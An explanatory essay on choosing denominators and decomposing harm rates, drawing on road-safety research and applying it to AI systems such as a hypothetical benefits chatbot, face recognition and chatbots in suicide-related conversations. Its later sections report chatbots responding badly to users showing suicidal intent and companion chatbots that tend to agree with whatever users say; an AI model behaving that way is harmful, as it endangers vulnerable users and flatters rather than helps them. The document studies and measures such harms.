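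Encounters are the easiest of the three to estimate from existing data but also the crudest, because a stay in which AI tidied the notes counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* reports that Duke Health, an American hospital system, manages more than 100 algorithms, including tools for summarizing notes and streamlining operations. In a hospital like that, nearly every stay probably involves AI somewhere, so the denominator is little more than a count of patients. The count of injuries is uncertain too, because there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event, according to Economou, an expert at Duke Health.

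Whichever denominator regulators choose, Santoro wants them to require separate figures by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. He calls a denominator without that breakdown "algorithmic bias in a new bottle". The choice of denominator still matters when the figures are broken down. If uninsured patients got half as much automated monitoring as insured patients and suffered the same number of injuries per stay, their injury rate per output would be twice as high. An analyst might then blame the model for a gap that came from the difference in monitoring.

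### The case for residents and the case for uses

The longest-running argument over denominators is whether to divide by residents or by use. In road safety, the public-health side prefers residents. Sivak, in *Traffic safety on two continents*, argues that every measure has its role, but that only deaths per population let us compare the toll of road travel with that of other leading causes of death and so decide where research and prevention should go. A rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, for example, can't be compared directly with a number of deaths from diabetes.

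Per-capita rates also show where most of the harm is. *Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Rates by Mode of Travel, United States* reports that 12.7 vehicle occupants, 1.6 pedestrians and 0.3 cyclists died per 100,000 Americans in 2004. Cycling is riskier than driving per trip, but an official who focused only on bicycles would miss most of the deaths. The National Research Council makes a similar point about two roads, one with 10 crashes in 12,000 miles of travel and the other with 100 crashes in 120,000. The crash rates are identical, but some people will argue for repairing the busier road first because that would help more people.

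Per-mile rates have also drawn an ethical objection. Richter and colleagues, quoted in the National Academies' *World and U.S. Safety Trends*, wrote in 2001 that dividing deaths by miles weighs the benefits of travel against the lives lost, as if extra mobility could make up for extra deaths. They added that a rate for a single mode of travel hides the option of moving people onto public transport, which is usually much safer.

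The National Academies chapter, which compares American road safety with that of other rich countries, uses deaths per vehicle-kilometre alongside total deaths. It mainly argues that most of what a road authority can do, such as redesigning a junction or enforcing a speed limit, works by making each kilometre safer, so only a rate per kilometre can show whether it worked. Between 1975 and 2008, annual road deaths fell by 66% in 15 other high-income countries and by 16% in the United States. Deaths fell in those countries because each kilometre became less deadly, not because people drove less, and Americans needed to understand that change to learn from it.

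A per-capita rate can also make a dangerous system look safe because few people use it. The National Academies point out that road deaths are relatively rare in the poorest countries because few trips are by motor vehicle, but deaths per vehicle-kilometre are high. Low use hid a racial gap in the same way in Raifman and Choma's cycling figures. A group that hardly uses a medical chatbot could look safe per resident, then suffer many more harms if a health service made the chatbot its main point of contact. Predicting the effect of wider use requires the per-use rate.

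Some advocates go further and accept only one denominator. The National Motorists Association, an American drivers' group, calls rates per resident and per licensed driver "meaningless" because they don't account for exposure. It cites North Dakota, which has 11.54 traffic deaths per 100,000 people compared with New Jersey's 9.73, but whose average driver covers more miles. The extra miles may well explain North Dakota's higher death rate, but a state planning its emergency services should still take that rate into account.

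On the other side, the League of American Bicyclists' *The Case for Making the Best of Limited Safety Data* quotes Frank Haight, the founding editor of *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, who called deaths per distance travelled "irrelevant to the public health question". As an example, the League notes that 37,423 people died on American roads in 2008 and 37,461 in 2016, yet the rate per mile fell by 6%. This is a weaker argument for dividing by residents than it looks, because the American population also grew by about 6%, so deaths per resident fell by almost as much as deaths per mile. If 38 more deaths can never count as progress, the objection applies to every denominator, and the League should use the plain count.

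Haight compared deaths per mile to lung cancer per cigarette, a figure nobody would use to judge the harm of smoking. The National Academies make the same comparison but reach the opposite conclusion. Few people would want health policy to aim for fewer deaths per cigarette, they write, but the public does want to travel and expects the roads to be safe. The two sides differ over whether the exposure is worth having. I expect most tenants who ask a housing chatbot about their rent want an answer, so errors per question are a fair measure of how well it serves them. A passer-by whose face the police scan usually gets nothing from the scan. If the police scanned ten times as many faces and made only five times as many mistakes, the error rate per scan would halve, but passers-by would face five times as many mistakes.

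Neither denominator is correct in general, but one of them is usually correct for a particular decision. Suppose an engineer halves the chance that a face recognition search leads to a wrongful arrest, and in the same year the police triple their searches. Wrongful arrests per resident rise by half, so an engineer who watched only that rate might abandon a change that worked. A city council deciding whether its police should have the software at all needs the rate per resident. The rate per search would show that the software had improved, but not that more residents had been wrongly arrested, and it can't be used to assess the option of stopping the searches altogether.

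## Working out the rates and splitting the gap

Different decisions need different rates, so an analyst often has to work out several from the same records and explain why they disagree. In an invented example, a city runs a chatbot that answers residents' questions about welfare benefits. Some of its wrong answers cost a resident money, for instance because a claim goes in after the deadline, and each such loss counts as one harm. These are a year's counts for two groups of residents.

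| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Queries | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms | 1,200 | 400 |

Dividing the harms by residents, users and queries in turn gives three rates for each group.

| Harms per | Group A | Group B | Rate ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 residents | 12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 users | 20 | 20 | 1 |
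| 1,000 queries | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Group A's harm rate is three times group B's per resident, equal to it per user, and half of it per query. Changing the denominator reverses which group fares worse, as it did for the teenagers in Baker's figures, even though the chatbot gives both groups wrong answers 1% of the time.

### Splitting a rate into parts

Decomposition means writing a rate as a product of parts to see which part produces the gap between groups. For the benefits chatbot, the rate per resident has four parts:

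harms per resident = users per resident × queries per user × wrong answers per query × harms per wrong answer

The formula is true by definition, because each part's denominator cancels the numerator of the part before it. Raifman and Choma converted deaths per mile to deaths per resident with a two-part decomposition.

| Part | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per resident | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
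| Queries per user | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Wrong answers per query | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harms per wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Harms per resident (product) | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1/3 |

Group B's residents are a third as likely to use the chatbot, and those who use it ask half as many questions. But when the chatbot gives them a wrong answer, they are twice as likely to lose money.

Leaving out the first part gives harms per user, with a ratio of 1/2 × 1 × 2 = 1. The ratio is 1 only because two gaps cancel out. A council that looked only at this rate would think that the chatbot treated the groups alike, and would not ask why its mistakes harm group B much more.

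A standard fairness audit would probably miss the problem too. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorts the measures used in AI ethics research by the type of harm each one signals. It lists 53 measures for quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some social groups, and 90.6% of them assess the model or its output. An auditor who applied one of these to the benefits chatbot would find 1% for both groups and report no gap. That finding would be correct, but the groups differ in what happens before a query reaches the model and after it answers.

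### Adding the parts with logarithms

When a rate is the product of several parts, the amount each part adds to the difference between two groups' rates depends on the order in which we change them, which makes the parts hard to compare. Suppose group B's share of users rose to group A's level. B's rate would go from 4 harms per 1,000 residents to 12, an increase of 8. But if B's harms per wrong answer had first fallen to A's level, the same rise in use would take the rate from 2 to 6, an increase of 4.

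Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which one must raise 2.718 to get that number. For group B compared with group A:

ln(1/3) = ln(1/3) + ln(1/2) + ln(1) + ln(2)

−1.10 = −1.10 − 0.69 + 0 + 0.69

A part with no gap has a logarithm of 0. Halving and doubling have logarithms of equal size and opposite sign, so here the −0.69 for fewer queries cancels the +0.69 for more harmful mistakes.

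Researchers often convert the logarithms into percentage shares of the gap. They can divide each logarithm by the total, −1.10, or divide its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, 2.48.

| Part | Logarithm | Share of the total | Share ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users per resident | −1.10 | 100% | 44% |
| Queries per user | −0.69 | 63% | 28% |
| Wrong answers per query | 0 | 0% | 0% |
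| Harms per wrong answer | +0.69 | −63% | 28% |

Both columns of shares add up to 100%, but both mislead. In the first, the number of users seems to explain the whole gap, yet queries explain another 63% of it. Most readers would take the second to mean that harms per wrong answer account for 28% of group B's advantage, when in fact they work against group B. Both methods do worse on the comparison per user, where the total gap is 0. The first would require dividing by zero, and the second would assign 50% each to queries and to harms per wrong answer even though there is no gap to split.

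When every part shifts the gap in the same direction, the two methods give the same shares and neither problem arises. An analyst should therefore look at the ratios first, and may find that the shares add no further information.

### Why men have more fatal crashes

The method comes from injury research. Li, Baker and colleagues (1998), in *Are Female Drivers Safer?*, used it to find out why American men were involved in more fatal crashes than women in 1990:

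fatal crashes per driver = miles per driver × crashes per mile × fatal crashes per crash

Men had 5.3 fatal crashes per 10,000 drivers, about three times women's 1.7. Li and colleagues attributed 51% of the difference to crash severity (the proportion of crashes that were fatal), 41% to the miles each driver covered, and 8% to crashes per mile. A reader would naturally conclude that men drove further, crashed slightly more often per mile and had much worse crashes.

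The shares can't support the middle part of that conclusion. Li, Braver and Chen (2003), in *Fragility versus excessive crash involvement as determinants of high death rates*, set out a formula for the shares that ignores signs, so two sets of ratios fit 51%, 41% and 8% equally well.

| Ratio of men's figure to women's | Severity | Miles per driver | Crashes per mile | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
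| If men crashed more per mile | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.10 | 3.1 |
| If women crashed more per mile | 1.99 | 1.74 | 0.90 | 3.1 |

The second set is almost certainly right. Li and colleagues conclude that women "do not seem to be safer" than men once exposure is taken into account, which would be odd if women had crashed less often per mile. Li, Braver and Chen also found that, from 1993 to 1997, women under 80 had about 10% more crashes per mile than men. So the 8% part most likely favoured men.

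However, the conclusion that women are no safer holds only when all crashes are counted together. On the second set of ratios, men still had about 1.8 times as many fatal crashes per mile as women (1.99 × 0.90). Li, Braver and Chen's data show the same pattern in drivers' own deaths among those aged 30 to 59.

| Drivers aged 30 to 59, 1993–1997 | Men | Women | Ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|
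| Drivers in crashes per 100 million miles | 374 | 423 | 0.88 |
| Driver deaths per 1,000 drivers in crashes | 2.16 | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| Driver deaths per 100 million miles | 0.81 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

The difference persisted in 2016–17, when men had 2.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and women had 1.3, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2023* (2025). The gap was largest among drivers in their twenties, at 3.9 for men and 1.6 for women, and much smaller among drivers aged 30 and over. Men also drove about a third more miles than women, and the AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey* found that they still reported more trips, minutes and miles in 2024. The choice of exposure measure doesn't seem to matter much here, since *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management*, a review of studies from several countries, reports that most researchers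 find a higher risk of death for men whichever measure they use.

A later Australian study seems at first to contradict the American results on both crashes and severity. Cullen, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Are there sex differences in crash and crash-related injury*, followed 20,806 newly licensed drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales for an average of 13 years, using police, hospital and death records. After adjusting for background and hours driven per week, they found that men had 1.25 times women's rate of crashes, but only 0.73 times women's rate of crashes that put the driver in hospital or killed them. Dividing 0.73 by 1.25 gives 0.58, so a crash was a little over half as likely to have such a serious result for a man as for a woman, whereas severity raised men's rate in the American figures.

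Most of the disagreement over severity probably arises because the studies counted different harms. Deaths are much rarer than hospital stays, and the two can rank groups differently even when the denominator is the same. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Women behind the wheel* (1998) gives rates for 1995 per 100 million kilometres driven. Male car drivers died at a rate of 0.76 and female drivers at 0.46, but women were hospitalised at a rate of 8.35 and men at 7.35. For the benefits chatbot, the ranking might likewise differ between small losses and evictions, so the analyst should define the harm as carefully as the exposure.

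The disagreement over crashes is harder to explain. Age doesn't account for it, because American women aged 16 to 19 also had slightly more crashes per mile than men of their age. Cullen and colleagues measured exposure in hours, which drivers reported only once, at the start. If the men's driving increased more than the women's over the next 13 years, or if the men drove farther in an hour, some of their extra crashes would reflect extra travel. Risk-taking may also have contributed, but differences in risk-taking, alcohol and drug use, training and experience together explained only about 15% of the men's excess.

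The severity part can be split further, because a person's chance of dying in a crash depends on how violent the crash is and how well their body and car withstand it. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) compared men and women in the same seats of similar vehicles, with the same use of seat belts and airbags. Women in their twenties to forties were about 20% more likely to die than men of the same age. If men's crashes were 1.7 times as deadly overall, and women were 1.2 times as likely to die in a comparable crash, the men's crashes must have been about twice as dangerous in themselves (1.7 × 1.2). This split matters to car makers, who can do little about how men drive but can design cars that protect women better. NHTSA reports that women's extra risk of death is 18% overall but 2.9% in vehicles from 2015 to 2020.

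### Pedestrians in the United States and Spain

Two studies of pedestrians show how much the parts can tell an analyst, and also how far they depend on what counts as exposure. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Why more male pedestrians die in vehicle-pedestrian collisions than females*, used American data for 2008 and 2009. Men died at 2.34 times women's rate per person, which they split as follows:

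2.34 = 0.995 (distance walked) × 1.191 (collisions per kilometre) × 1.976 (deaths per collision)

Men and women each walked about 183 kilometres a year, so exposure explained almost none of the gap. Distance accounted for 1% of it, collisions for 20% and deaths per collision for 79%. The distance part works in the opposite direction from the other two, but it is too small to matter much. The shares have no confidence intervals because, as Zhu and colleagues note, nobody had developed a method for calculating them, so the share for collisions could be well above or below 20%.

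In Spain, Onieva-García, Martínez-Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates*, split pedestrian death rates from 1993 to 2011 in the same way, but they counted as exposure only the time or distance in which a vehicle could hit someone. They estimated it from crashes in which the driver had broken a rule and the pedestrian had not. Men aged 35 to 44 died at about four times the rate of women of that age:

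4.03 ≈ 0.82 (exposure) × 1.45 (collisions per unit of exposure) × 3.37 (deaths per collision)

Onieva-García and colleagues keep the minus signs in their shares, which are −11% for exposure, +21% for collisions and +68% for deaths per collision. The shares add up to 100% without their signs but only 78% with them. Keeping the signs is clearly better than dropping them, because readers can see that men's lower exposure made the gap smaller. For the benefits chatbot, the same method gives −44% for users, −28% for queries, 0% for wrong answers and +28% for harms per wrong answer. A minus sign here marks a part that lowers group B's rate.

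Among Spanish pedestrians, deaths per collision accounted for the largest part of the gap in death rates between men and women at most ages, but not at the oldest. At ages 85 to 94, men died at 2.59 times the rate of women, and the largest part of that gap was exposure, which was 1.72 times as high for men. A decomposition for all ages together would not have shown this. Pedestrians aged 75 to 84 died at 11.5 times the rate of children under 15. They had 4.1 times the exposure and 5.7 times as many deaths per collision, but about half as many collisions per unit of exposure.

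The American and Spanish exposure figures measure different things, so they can't be used to determine whether Spanish men walk less than American men. But an error in measuring exposure cancels out of the overall gap, as it did with Raifman and Choma's mileage, and only moves some of the gap from one part to an adjacent one. Suppose some people in group B share accounts on the benefits chatbot, so it has 25,000 users there, not 20,000. Users per resident rise from 0.2 to 0.25 and queries per user fall from 5 to 4, but their product is still 1 query per resident. An analyst who doubts the number of users can merge the two parts into queries per resident and lose only the distinction between them.

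### What each part suggests fixing

Li, Braver and Chen mainly studied older drivers, and their results show why splitting a death rate into crashes per mile and deaths per crash matters for policy. American drivers aged 80 or over died at 13 times the rate per mile of drivers aged 30 to 59. For men, this ratio combined 3 times as many crashes per mile with 4.3 times as many deaths per crash. Men aged 70 to 74 had about twice the death rate of the younger men but only 1.1 times the crash rate, and nearly all the rest of the gap came from their greater chance of dying in a crash. Li, Braver and Chen therefore recommended better protection for older people in cars, whereas a licensing authority that saw only the death rate might want to take them off the road.

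A gap in users per resident may or may not reflect poor access. Group B may use the benefits chatbot less because its members have good human advisers, or because they have no smartphone or don't read the language well. Improving access without lowering the harm rate would also increase the number of harms. If group B had as many users per resident and as many queries per user as group A, its 600,000 queries would lead to 2,400 harms at its present rate, twice as many as group A suffers.

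A gap in queries per user can have a good or a bad cause. Group B's users might ask five questions a year because the chatbot settles their problems quickly, or because they give up. The records can help distinguish these causes, for example by showing whether people who stop asking go on to claim the benefit.

The developer is responsible for wrong answers per query. If this rate differed between groups, the developer could test the model on each group's questions and correct whatever it handles badly. In the example the rate is the same for both groups, unless they ask questions of different difficulty, so improving the model would reduce harm without changing any ratio between them. Halving the error rate, for instance, would prevent 600 harms in group A and 200 in group B.

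A gap in harms per wrong answer suggests that the groups differ in what happens after the chatbot replies. Group B's members may have no savings to cover a missed payment, or nobody to tell them that an answer looks wrong. The city could let people correct a claim after the deadline, have staff check answers about large sums, or pay people back. If these measures brought group B's harms per wrong answer down to group A's level, they would prevent 200 harms, the same number that halving the error rate would prevent in group B, and the gap in harms per query would close.

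*AI Mismatches* (2025) offers developers a grid to use before they build anything. One axis is how well they expect the model to perform, and the other is how serious its errors would be. Errors that are rare but severe, or common but mild, might be acceptable. The grid is useful because it keeps these two parts of the decomposition separate, but a single position for the whole system would average over groups A and B. To compare the groups, developers would have to place the system on the grid once for each.

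These repairs may not work as the arithmetic predicts, because the formula assumes that the other parts stay fixed when one changes. If the city recruited 40,000 new users from group B, they might be poorer than the existing users and lose money more often when the AI makes a mistake. If it added a warning that answers may be wrong, people might check them more carefully, but they might also ask fewer questions and miss benefits they could have claimed. The pedestrian studies have a similar limit. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the gap between men and women came from differences in deaths per collision, but they could only list possible reasons, such as alcohol, vehicle speed and time of day.

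## Finding the denominator when nobody has counted it

In the last section's benefits chatbot example, the users and queries were already counted. Analysts of real systems seldom have those counts, so they estimate exposure from surveys, registers and logs that other people created for other purposes. Any error in the estimate also makes the harm rate wrong. If the exposure estimate is 20% too low, the rate is 25% too high.

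### Travel surveys, licences and odometers

Estimates of deaths per mile for American groups depend on the National Household Travel Survey (NHTS), in which each recorded trip represents a large number of unrecorded ones. A few wrong answers can therefore distort a national total. In the 2017 survey, according to Raifman and Choma, walks of more than 30 miles were rare but made up 25% of the weighted walking mileage. Most of that came from five walks of more than 1,000 miles each.

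Raifman and Choma dropped these walks. The walks they kept add up to about 24.6 billion miles a year, so the dropped ones must have come to about 8 billion. If the five longest had all come from Black respondents, keeping them would have added more than 4 billion miles to the 2.9 billion that Black Americans walked. The Black death rate would then have fallen from 40.9 to less than 17 per 100 million miles, below the white rate of 18.8. The NHTS team reported wider margins of error for walking mileage in 2017 than in earlier surveys, and suspected that outliers like these were the reason.

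A change in how exposure is measured can also look like a change in danger. The NHTS began measuring trip distances by computer in 2017. In a preliminary check, its staff found that this method put car trips at about 10% shorter than people's own estimates did. Deaths per mile would appear to rise by about 11% after the switch, even if nothing had changed on the roads.

For the next survey, in 2022, the Federal Highway Administration sent out 72,822 invitations and got complete answers from 7,893 households. The transport news site Streetsblog reports in *Survey Says* (2024) that the sample was 94% smaller than in 2017 and included only 298 cycling trips. Black Americans rode about 4% of the cycling miles in 2017. If they made 4% of the 298 trips, about 12 trips would have to represent the cycling of some 40 million people. The survey also recorded 60% fewer walking trips than in 2017, and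 Streetsblog suspects that much of the drop came from new methods. If the number of pedestrian deaths stayed the same, dividing it by the 2022 trips would make walking look two and a half times as deadly as in 2017.

Licence registers are cheap to use and nearly complete, but using them as the denominator treats a taxi driver and a person who drives twice a year as equally exposed. Odometers accurately record how far a car has travelled, but not who was in it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Developing a Best Estimate of Annual Vehicle Mileage for 2009 NHTS Vehicles* (2011) describes how to estimate a car's yearly mileage from its odometer, its owner's estimate, or one sampled day of driving. One day is a poor guide to a single car's yearly mileage, but these errors tend to average out over thousands of cars.

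Owners' estimates of their mileage are often far off. McNeill (2006), of the California Department of Insurance, compared customers' estimates with odometer readings from two smog checks. About 65% of the estimates were within 5,000 miles of the truth, but that is a wide margin when the average American car covers only about 10,000 miles a year. More than half of the customers gave too low a figure, perhaps because insurers charge more for longer distances.

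If every group misjudged its mileage by the same proportion, the rate ratio between groups would not change. But Prieger, an economist at the University of California, Davis, found that people exaggerate how far their mileage is from the average, which distorts the ratio. Suppose one group drives 8,000 miles a year per person and another 12,000, with the same death rate per mile. If both exaggerate their difference from the 10,000-mile average by half, they report 7,000 and 13,000. The group that drives less then appears to have a death rate per mile 24% higher than the other's.

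### Logs, surveys and guesses about AI users

An AI provider's usage log can count every query but may hold little information about the person who typed it. It can also include accounts with extremely high usage, because some belong to scripts and some to people who use a chatbot all day.

Suppose a script sends the benefits chatbot 100,000 queries a year from an address in group B's part of the city. This doubles group B's queries to 200,000 and cuts its rate from 4 harms per 1,000 queries to 2, the same as group A's, so the gap disappears. The rate per user hardly changes, since the script adds one account to 20,000. Comparing the per-query and per-user rates is therefore a quick way to spot the problem.

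The analyst could cap the number of queries that count from any one account, much as Raifman and Choma set a limit of 30 miles. But while walking 1,000 miles in a day is impossible, some people do send a chatbot thousands of messages. Mengesha and colleagues note that several of the people whose suicides made the news had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. A cap would remove the exposure that matters most for suicide, so it is better to identify and exclude the scripts and leave heavy human users in.

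Population surveys can record age, sex and ethnicity, which logs often lack, but their estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, and an October 2025 survey in which 35% of adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly. The second figure should be much lower than the first, because mental health is only one part of health and weekly use is a stricter condition. The difference in age explains some of the discrepancy, and the wording probably explains more. An analyst who took one group's exposure from the first survey and another group's from the second would get a meaningless rate ratio.

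Companies can also publish figures in transparency reports, but they choose what to include. OpenAI has published the share of its weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not done so for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues expect little help from the law. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to make those reports public. Laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most catastrophic harms.

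When a log doesn't record a user's group, an analyst may try to guess it. A first name suggests a person's sex, and a surname and postcode can be checked against census figures to estimate the chance that the person is Black. Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, used a similar method for income. They matched drivers' addresses to census tracts, which are roughly neighbourhood-sized areas, and treated drivers from the poorest quarter of tracts as low-income. As a check, they found that 76% of these drivers scored 7 or more out of 10 on a separate deprivation index. But that index also describes neighbourhoods, so the check shows only that the areas were poor, not that the drivers were.

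Wrong guesses about which group a query came from usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot causes 4 harms per 1,000 queries in one group and 1 per 1,000 in another, both groups send equally many queries, and the guess is wrong for one query in five in each group. The measured rates are then 3.4 and 1.6 per 1,000, so the gap looks about twofold instead of fourfold.

Sorting harms and queries into groups by different methods can bias the rates, for example if you ask people who complain for their ethnicity but guess everyone else's. If guessing finds only 80% of a group's queries, that group's rate comes out 25% too high. Traffic death rates are biased in the same way when death certificates and the census record race differently.

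### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates of harm and exposure into four tiers.

| Tier | How the analyst gets the figure | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads it from an authoritative source | Someone has counted it, as with compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combines partial sources and proxies | Several sources each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
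| 4 | Declines to estimate | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree |

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an analyst uses in place of an exposure nobody has counted. For instance, to estimate how many people voice-cloning scams could reach, an analyst could multiply each age group's census population by the share of survey respondents who report scam attempts. The comparison across groups is only as certain as the less certain of its two estimates, harm and exposure.

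A proxy can be reasonable for total exposure but not for the split between groups. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates the exposure of Waymo's self-driving cars by interpolating between mileage milestones that the company announced. That gives about 116 million miles in four cities over the study period, June 2025 to April 2026. The paper divides these miles between the cities using each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to the end of 2025. On these figures, Austin has about 10 reported crashes per million miles and Phoenix about 3.

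A city where the service has grown recently has a larger share of current miles than of past ones. If Austin is such a city, its estimated exposure is too low and its crash rate too high. The ranking of the cities could then be wrong even if the total of 116 million miles is right.

Incident databases can set a lower limit on harm, but for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide, that limit was nearly useless. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general reports like these, they found one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

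### Estimating harmful conversations about suicide

Because no company publishes the number of conversations in which users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They took the 18% who are American and scaled up to cover other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. Then they applied OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations. To estimate the harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how often its models respond badly in these conversations: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

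The steps are easiest to follow for a single week at each end of the period.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans using a chatbot that week | 34 million | 243 million |
| Of these, with conversations about suicide (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of responses that are bad | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations that week | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Over each year, these figures add up to the totals in the first section, where conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million while bad ones rose only 1.7-fold.

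On the same assumptions, bad conversations rose to nearly 150,000 a week in July 2025 and then fell by about four fifths. By December there were slightly fewer a week than in January 2024, with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method misses a spike that reverses within a year, and this looks like one. A regulator who read only the yearly totals would miss the fall and conclude that harm was still growing.

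The whole calculation depends on assumptions that the data can't check.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The 0.15% that OpenAI reported in October 2025 also held in every earlier week | Exposure may have grown by more or less than threefold |
| Americans talk to ChatGPT about suicide as often as other users do | The totals for both years are too high or too low |
| Users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users | The error grows, because ChatGPT's share of users is shrinking |
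| Each affected user has one such conversation a week | The total misses repeat conversations and counts long ones more than once |
| Everyone uses ChatGPT's default model or something equally safe | The fall in the rate may be true only of OpenAI's newer models |

The harm figure also depends on the exposure figure, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated it by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Any consistent error in the number of conversations therefore cancels out of the rate, so the fall from 60% to about a third comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers' simulation, which put the chance of a falling rate at 59%, instead draws the errors in harm and exposure separately and bases their size on rough judgment.

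Mengesha and colleagues treat all conversations alike regardless of the user's age, so the estimate includes no separate figure for teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to a suicide. They also apply ChatGPT's figures to platforms such as Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. These chatbots are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user says. In a spring 2025 survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% did so for emotional support.

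Suppose teenagers had 10% of the conversations in both years and their chatbots kept responding badly 60% of the time. Bad conversations with teenagers would have tripled, from 240,000 to 720,000, even though the overall rate could have fallen to about 33% if the rate for adults fell to about 30%. To find out whether this happened, we would need the number of conversations and the share of bad responses for each age group, for both the companions and ChatGPT. The 0.15% isn't enough because it is an average over users of all ages.

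### Using innocent drivers as a sample

Road researchers have a way to compare groups without any outside measure of exposure. When one driver causes a crash by running into another who did nothing wrong, the innocent driver was simply in the way. Over many crashes, the innocent drivers should be close to a random sample of everyone on the road, so a group's share of them is an estimate of its share of the driving. This method is called quasi-induced exposure, and *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* gives its basic formula:

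relative crash risk = group's share of drivers at fault ÷ group's share of drivers not at fault

If drivers under 25 are 20% of those at fault and 10% of those not at fault, their relative risk is 20/10, or 2. For older drivers it is 80/90, or 0.89, so younger drivers cause crashes at 2.25 times the rate of older ones for the same amount of driving. The method can only compare groups and can't give the number of crashes per mile. Onieva-García and colleagues used a version of it to estimate Spanish pedestrians' exposure.

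Wang and colleagues used only the drivers who were not at fault in crashes to estimate how much of the driving by 16- and 17-year-olds in North Carolina was by unlicensed teenagers. In about 90,000 crashes from 1991 to 2016, 1.2% of the 16-year-old drivers not at fault and 1.7% of the 17-year-old drivers not at fault had never had a licence. In the ten years around a change to the licensing rules, the shares for both ages together were 3.3% for Black teenagers and 1.3% for white teenagers.

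Surveys had suggested much more unlicensed driving than Wang and colleagues' figures do. In one Californian survey, 36% of the Black teenagers who drove had no licence. Surveys count people, while Wang and colleagues' figures measure driving. A teenager who borrows a car for an hour a month counts as one driver in a survey but adds very little to the total amount of driving, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the denominator. Some of it may also come from unlicensed drivers who leave before the police arrive.

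The method works only if the innocent drivers are a random sample. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing innocent drivers in two-vehicle and three-vehicle crashes, on the theory that a third vehicle is more likely to be there by chance. They call the two groups highly similar, which is true for age and sex but less so for race. Black teenagers were 15% of the innocent drivers in two-vehicle crashes and 12% in three-vehicle crashes. If the 12% is closer to the truth, a Black-to-white rate ratio from the two-vehicle crashes would be about a fifth too low. The difference may arise because three-vehicle crashes happen on busier roads, but it is large enough to matter for a comparison by race.

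The method also depends on police assigning fault fairly. Officers recorded no contributing action for 32.1% of white drivers and 31.8% of Black drivers, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that race did not affect these judgments. The similar shares are reassuring but not conclusive, since they could also result if one group drove more carefully and officers judged it more harshly.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to self-driving cars because few companies that run them publish mileage. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so the ratio of hitting to being hit is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, meaning other vehicles ran into them about eight times for every time they ran into another vehicle.

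This method assumes that how often a car is hit depends only on how much it drives. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often, their exposure will look larger than it is, and their ratio will be too low. If their braking doubled the number of times others hit them, the corrected ratio would be 0.24. Jang argues that there is no sign of this in the data, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). But a car that brakes hard may still be moving when the one behind hits it, so these figures don't rule out abrupt braking.

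Jang also shows that how a crash is classified can depend on who describes it. Companies write the accounts of their own crashes. The recorded points of contact showed the self-driving car hitting the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model that read the companies' accounts classified only 7 of those crashes the same way. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the points of contact, which leave less room for a company's framing.

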